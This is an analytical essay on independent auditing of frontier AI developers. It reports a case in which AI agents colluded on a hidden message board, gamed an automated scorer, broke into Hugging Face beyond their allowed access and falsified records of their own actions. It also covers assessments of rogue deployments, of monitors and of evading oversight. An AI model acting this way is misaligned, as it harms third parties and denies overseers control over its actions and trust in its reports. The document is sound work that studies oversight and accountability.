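A safety case can be inadequate even if the model is safe. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a sound safety case would lower that to 0.5 percent. If a reviewer shows that the safety case provides no evidence of safety, your estimate should return to about 5 percent. It might be somewhat higher if you think the developer of a safe model would have found better evidence.

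METR accepted the conclusion of the automated R&D section only because of outside evidence, some of which came from months of public use and so would not be available before a model's release. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have graded some objections critical if the answers were not good enough.

Reviewers should say whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion and, separately, whether they believe the conclusion given everything they know. The second judgment is more useful for deciding what to do with the current model, while the first helps predict whether the developer's next report will deserve trust.

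### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why a safety case completed the year before had failed to prevent the accident.

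BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was one of them. BAE Systems gave the others the impression it had finished the task, and the ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

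Anyone who had traced the safety claim back to the list of hazards would have seen that much of the list was unfinished. There was an independent adviser, but their independence didn't help because they hadn't read the documents.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Years without a fire are weak evidence about the risk from a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe. METR also appealed to a track record, months of public use, but drew a different inference from it. If a widely available model could automate a whole scientific field, somebody would probably have done it and told people. Public use is therefore fairly good evidence about the abilities of Opus 4.6, though much weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour.

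Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes wider problems with military safety cases. Auditors tended to check process rather than substance. The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and people wrote them to show that equipment was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. He also quotes a witness at an earlier rail crash inquiry, who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

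The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Reviewers of an AI developer's safety case can guard against this problem by interviewing the staff who respond to a monitor's alarms, as well as those who wrote the report about the monitor.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces stop outsourcing their safety cases and call them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming safety. He objected to outsiders writing the cases, which does not count against outsiders reviewing them, and he called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Anthropic already follows both recommendations, since its own staff write its "risk reports", but neither the name nor in-house authorship guarantees that anyone will look hard for hazards.

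### Do reviewers find planted flaws in arguments?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how many planted flaws human reviewers find in a safety case. The closest evidence comes from reviews of other kinds of documents and from AI reviewers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

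Omissions are probably hard for people to notice too, since nothing on the page looks wrong. If so, reviewers are more likely to approve a safety case that leaves out a hazard than one that discusses it badly. But results from psychology papers may not carry over to safety cases, and Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by reporting many problems.

AI tools have had mixed results in reviewing safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The models could find and describe some problems, but they sometimes invented others or made remarks too general to be of much use. Models have improved since then, but reviewers should still check whether an AI-generated comment applies to the particular argument, because a comment like "consider additional evidence"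 could be made about any safety case.

An experiment could test whether starting from the developer's argument makes omissions harder for reviewers to notice. It could adapt the method of *Tampered ML* (2026), which took machine-learning experiments from published papers and inserted a realistic flaw into each design. Human validators saw the original and altered designs side by side, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential. For safety cases, researchers could delete a hazard from some published cases and weaken an inference in others. Half the reviewers could read the case straight away, and the other half could first write their own list of hazards.

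### When the assessor writes its own account

In the reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly assessed conclusions that Anthropic had chosen. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead made its own assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside those companies, which it reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, public information and the results of its three-week red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one in May.

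METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected agents to find this substantially easier within months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

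During almost the same weeks, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. The two conclusions are compatible because a small rogue deployment would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. The joint report covers four companies, so readers can't assume that every detail applies to Anthropic. But a reviewer who assessed only the risk of catastrophe could have agreed that it was very low without telling the public what the agents could already do.

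METR acknowledges that a company could silently withdraw from the exercise at any point before approving the use of its private information, so the public can't tell whether the four participants were the only ones that started. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

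The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but METR still depended on good relations with them. METR acknowledges this affected its decisions, including how hard it objected to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report is better evidence about the industry's general situation than about which company has the worst safeguards.

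### Should reviewers start from the developer's argument?

A developer knows its system far better than a newcomer does, so reviewers can use its written argument to decide where to look instead of spending their first week finding out which tests exist. A developer that has committed to specific claims also can't easily dismiss bad news by saying the test was never important. In the pilot, METR's question about training pressure mattered because Anthropic had claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning.

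Reviews can also correct developers' overconfidence in their own safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps in an argument that a Google DeepMind model was incapable of scheming. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company in particular. They expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest, but worry that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

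The main disadvantage is that the developer decides what the report covers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised Anthropic's August 2026 report for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threats. Reviewers may also spend all their time checking the developer's detailed arguments and have none left to look for anything else.

A review can also improve a document without revealing much about the model. One of the two corrections METR expected to the automated R&D section was to add the word "modest" to a description of possible improvements to the model's tools. This would make the description more accurate, but the survey would remain uninformative. The question about training pressure was more valuable because it led Anthropic to discover something about how it had trained its model.

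An assessor who writes an independent account of the risk avoids some of these problems, but this takes more access and work, and the assessor can also overlook hazards. A small team can get part of the benefit by spending its first day with only a plain description of the system and its uses, before reading the developer's argument. The team writes down how the system could cause serious harm and what evidence would be reassuring, then compares its notes with the safety case. If the safety case omits a serious hazard that the team listed, the team should ask the developer about it before checking the details.

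## A worked example: the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They published their working conditions in unusual detail, along with a history of their misunderstandings. Readers can therefore see how scope, access and time affected the findings, which is rarely possible with an AI audit.

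### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified weakness did not give an attacker a way in.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through an improvised message board and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that ended on 13 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement only on 20 July, four days after Hugging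 Face disclosed the attack.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three stays.

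| Condition | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI; nearly all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files from the board |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000; no access to the main model |
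| Company systems | No direct access, but they could request more data |
| Payment | None |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed in late July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

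METR had proposed a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the underlying "motives" of misbehaving agents as central to that proposal. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

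The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could not examine attacks on unrelated targets, the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

### What more time and data changed

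METR's timeline shows how incomplete the account would have been if the investigation had ended on schedule.

| Stay | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better picture of the types of message and the agents' reasoning about ethics; still unclear how sophisticated their coordination was |
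| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A chronology of the joint projects, the role of a major coordinator, and evidence that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method was reasonable for studying the break-in but poor for finding out what led to it, because most activity on the board before the attack concerned ways to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer. A search for signs of intrusion could easily miss agents that worked only on that.

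For the third stay, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search. It picked out every transcript that mentioned the main board from the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July. Some of these transcripts were also in the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300.

The investigators also measured how much of the activity their transcripts were missing. During the second stay, they took 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could find the agent behind only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. With the larger set of transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced each one, and probably identified the agents behind another six. It concluded that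 it now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

This measurement may have helped the investigators get the data. On 3 August, they had asked for broader records but offered to proceed without them if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting the records would take substantial time. In their next draft, the investigators wrote that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this, collected a more complete set of records and invited them back. Other auditors could try the same approach, since a developer may find a measured gap in a forthcoming report harder to accept than a general complaint about access.

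#### The conclusions that changed

The word PHASEONE appeared often in the messages and in the agents' reasoning, and the investigators at first took it for a phase of one of the large joint projects. On the third stay, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually meant an agent that had taken over the work of the board's founder, which had a similar name. This successor was one of the most important participants. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

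The team also discovered only on its third stay that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, which earlier searches for deception had missed. When it searched specifically for such falsification, it found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its record. It could not rule out subtler falsification.

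Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the team's understanding of the agents' collective aims also shifted greatly during the last stay, and that some of the main points became clear only on its final day. The investigators might well have learned more from a seventh or eighth day, since they learned so much on the last. They also had no time to read much of the analysis from several of their searches, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

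### Relying on AI to read the evidence

The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many ran to several million tokens. At 20,000 tokens an hour, the pace assumed earlier for careful reading, one transcript of 2 million tokens takes 100 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total, which is not enough to read two such transcripts.

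The team gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The model's safety filters interfered at first because the material was about hacking, so OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first stay to 400 million on the last. Auditors who expect to analyse this much material should negotiate filters and usage limits before they arrive.

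Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that it missed others.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board". The news site Semafor pointed out that this was the message board where the agents were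 plotting, not a board of directors.

#### Using a suspect as a witness

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Critics objected that an investigation like this would fail completely if the models were scheming together. METR largely concedes the point. It didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have, and it suggests that reading the transcripts might have made the model more likely to cooperate with other agents. Greenblatt defends the approach by saying the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from the model in this case.

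The errors METR describes look more like carelessness and excessive sympathy than a cover-up, but a model acting to protect the agents could have made some of the same errors. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

Researchers have since measured how well AI models investigate such incidents. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark based on a different message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on an obscure German wiki and which people had already investigated. The best models covered up to 51 percent of the findings, and they did better with more time. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from a company's internal use of its own models. This held even when the researchers altered the data to make the agents look like Anthropic's,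 so loyalty to OpenAI is probably not the whole explanation. An investigator who used only OpenAI's models would be more likely to overlook internal use as a possible source of the agents.

The team checked some of the AI's work against other evidence. For example, the transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the analysis agents helped estimate them. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were at most a few minutes off. This is good evidence for the chronology, but the investigators had no comparable way to check most judgements about why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did.

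### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR and Redwood's investigation had informed OpenAI's analysis, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to it.

Both reports attribute most of the activity to the internal research model and describe impossible tasks as an important cause. OpenAI adds that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Both reports also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders.

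OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board. But they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not actually running that check.

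METR's evidence comes from an AI classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as having shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Because many agents had both motives, OpenAI's description is incomplete rather than wrong. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can deal with stolen answers by protecting them better, but agents that try to defeat the checking process may also interfere with other kinds of oversight.

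The reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Perhaps OpenAI keeps another log that the agents could not alter, or was describing different attempts. An outside reader can't tell. METR could have raised a discrepancy like this if it had seen OpenAI's draft.

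#### What only OpenAI could report

Some of the most important facts appear only in OpenAI's report, because the agreement kept the investigators from examining them. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI shut down the affected system on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

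OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. For instance, one agent got access to a program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for copying it. Agents had also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. One researcher had told METR that training the agents to collaborate might explain why they followed one another's instructions, but the investigators could not pursue this.

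OpenAI's reassurances are harder to evaluate. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it expanded that monitoring after the incident, and detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, though CrowdStrike was a paid adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. METR could not check any of this under its agreement.

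OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR did not publish the wording either, but it reported that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness, which makes it hard to argue that they misunderstood the task.

### Criticism of the terms

Critics called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, especially since the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions to see what had caused its behaviour. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either, because the company had locked the model away after the incident, but the investigation still lacked those experiments.

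Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn. The team had seen only one transcript from before 6 July, and in it an agent had already come across a message board where other agents were working together. In their view, OpenAI was getting credit for an independent investigation that couldn't explain how the behaviour began, because the evidence didn't go back far enough.

Others argued that the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the investigators back. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

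METR answers part of this criticism in its report. It lists the exclusions, marks the paraphrases, and states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where the text says so. The investigators also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They changed some emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments but stand by their substantive conclusions.

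The admission is a good reason to be careful with the report's tone, such as its praise for OpenAI's openness, but a weaker reason to doubt the main findings, many of which embarrass the company. If the investigators had withdrawn, they would have avoided the charge of lending OpenAI credibility, but the public would have had only OpenAI's description of the agents' motives and might not have learned that some transcripts contained false records.

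### Where the chain held and where it broke

Scope was clearly the weakest of the chain's four links (scope, visibility, noticing, and reporting and action) in this investigation. The decision to let the tests continue in June and the training that rewarded cheating were probably as important as anything the agents wrote to one another, but the investigators had almost no chance of assessing either, no matter how many transcripts they received.

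Within the agreed scope, the third set of transcripts raised the share of activity the team could see from roughly 30 percent to a little over 90 percent. The team could now trace nearly every message to the agent that had written it, which helped them identify the coordinator.

By contrast, evidence of the falsified records was probably available by the second stay. If the records were spread evenly, about 20 of the first 285 transcripts would have contained some. The investigators missed them because they first searched for deception in general and relied on AI to read the results. A search specifically for tampering might have found them ten days earlier.

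The team published its findings only ten days after it left OpenAI for the last time. It is less clear whether anyone acted on them, because OpenAI announced stricter isolation, wider monitoring and changes to training but did not link particular changes to the findings. The agreement also did not let the investigators judge OpenAI's plan. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking one part of OpenAI's defences, its internal monitoring system, and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

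## Independence, publication rights and follow-up

An audit can fail even when the auditor notices a serious flaw. The auditor may tone the finding down to stay on good terms with the developer, the developer may remove it from the public report, or everyone may read it and do nothing. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, whose report OpenAI could redact, admitted that concern about future invitations had affected their judgement calls. Outsiders rarely learn what AI auditors saw, so they can't tell how much such pressure distorts the audits, though researchers were able to check this in one other industry.

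### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and followed both groups for two years.

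At the plants in the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then visited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

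The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A simple model suggests why they might work best in combination. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if:

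c × L > r × V

Here c is the chance of a back-check, L is what the auditor loses if a back-check exposes a false report, r is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the future profit from that client. Suppose a client is worth $500,000 and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. An honest harsh report then costs the auditor $200,000 on average. If 20 percent of reports are back-checked, the penalty for a false one would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh that loss. If the plant has no say in who audits it next, r is close to zero and a small penalty is enough.

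### What carries over to AI

Payment is probably a smaller problem in AI audits than access. METR took no money for the Hugging Face investigation, and some other evaluators also refuse payment. But an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models needs developers to keep inviting it. Paying auditors from a central fund would not change that, because someone other than the developer would have to choose them.

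Choosing audit teams at random would be difficult because few are qualified and they specialise in different things. A lottery could send experts on the internal workings of models to investigate a company's alarm procedures. A government body could instead keep a short list of qualified teams for each type of risk and draw from it. The developer could still object to individuals on security grounds, but it would have to give a reason.

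Back-checks carry over more easily. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model, with the same access. This would expose invented or exaggerated results, but it would be less likely to catch honest mistakes, since two competent teams can overlook the same flaw.

The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits, because Gujarat had numerical limits and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding them. When an auditor reports honestly on an AI model, there is often no such limit and no regulator to enforce one.

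### The September pledges and the argument over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more access than this, equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees. The difference matters because ordinary employees of an AI company may not be able to open its most sensitive files.

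Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

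The companies' reasons were that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators who had worked inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. One of the two people mentioned possible safeguards, such as having the company's employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both safeguards have drawbacks for the audit. Staff may be less candid when a colleague is watching, and a ban on simultaneous work would tie up scarce evaluators and rule out joint assessments of several companies, like METR's in early 2026. The fear of leaks is still reasonable. Information that is both secret and important is hard to handle. For example, how a company rewards its model during training is valuable to competitors, but it is also the best evidence of whether training encouraged deception. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies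 told Reuters that such information leads to arguments and redactions.

The account relies on anonymous sources and describes opening positions as well as serious demands, so it doesn't show what the companies eventually agreed to. Much of what OpenAI agreed to became public in November.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table combines the evaluators' announcements with the terms that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

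| Evaluator | Team and length | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Do models try to subvert the controls on them, and would anyone detect it? | Selected models, training data and records of training changes; monitoring systems; approved staff |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did the company's tests and monitors miss? | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
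| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task)? | A handful of models with unedited reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | What do a model's internals show about problems during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

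These are good questions, and several would have been out of scope for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities in investigating it.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Helping a developer find faults during training may make its models safer, but the public shouldn't count that help as an independent check.

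#### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a further rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but perhaps not what it was. The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may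 have misremembered, but it lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish claims that only employees' accounts can support.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unlisted employee with bad news therefore couldn't discuss it with them without the company knowing first. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

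Some staff may be nervous even about approved conversations. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but if employees do share that fear, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever their contracts allow.

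Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an internal model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

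#### How the terms compare with the pledge

None of this amounts to employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rejects the comparison outright. An ordinary employee can read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to other employees on the first day. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that no evaluator can read those messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

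OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which gives that expectation some support. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's promise.

### "One part of one model's training"

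The programme drew a public complaint within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while discussions continued.

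The two statements are partly compatible. Apollo's work has two stages, and Chen may have meant that access would start narrow and widen later. But OpenAI's announcement had promised broader access even for the first stage, including public and unreleased models, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. It would be hard to provide all of these through access to one part of one model's training. The public evidence favours Apollo's position, although the announcement also described the models as "selected", which gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over which ones to include.

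Three of Apollo's four questions become harder to answer if the narrow reading stands. Evaluators who can study only a piece of one training run can't establish whether models attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo had been asked to examine. Before the dispute, Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

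Outsiders know about the disagreement because Apollo Research had made the right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the deal. Without that right, an evaluator would have had to either accept the narrower scope in silence or leave without giving a reason. Other auditors should ask for the same right before negotiating anything else, because an honest developer loses little by granting it. They should also get the scope in writing, including the names of the models and training runs, before anyone announces the project.

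### Audit cards

Readers of an audit report need to know about limits like these. When Leon Staufer and colleagues examined existing reports, they found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. As a remedy, they proposed the audit card in 2025, a short, structured summary of how an evaluation was done.

The proposed card has six headings. Here they are filled in with the terms that Transluce has published for its pilot.

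| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | A nonprofit research lab, unpaid; OpenAI approves the individual staff members |
| Scope | OpenAI's alignment tests for models after their main training |
| Methods | Review of tests and transcripts, plus some of Transluce's own tools and tests |
| Access and resources | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices |
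| Integrity of the process | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal models stay private |
| Review | Disputes go to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |

A finished card should record both the access the auditors were promised and the access they received. Transluce plans to list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will follow AEF-1, a reporting standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For Apollo, a comparison of promised and actual access may be the most informative part of the report.

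Cards are weakened by the fact that auditors fill them in themselves, and an auditor who has softened a finding is unlikely to write that down. But a card makes some omissions visible, and cards would make it easier to compare audits and see whether the ones with deeper access found more. The AI Assurance Levels described earlier could go on the card as a single line, though the detail underneath would be more useful to a specialist.

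### What the rules require

Much of this depends on goodwill, because the law gives outside auditors few rights.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an audit. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

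The code calls for "adequate" access and time, which a developer and an evaluator may understand very differently, and it doesn't give evaluators a general right to publish. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

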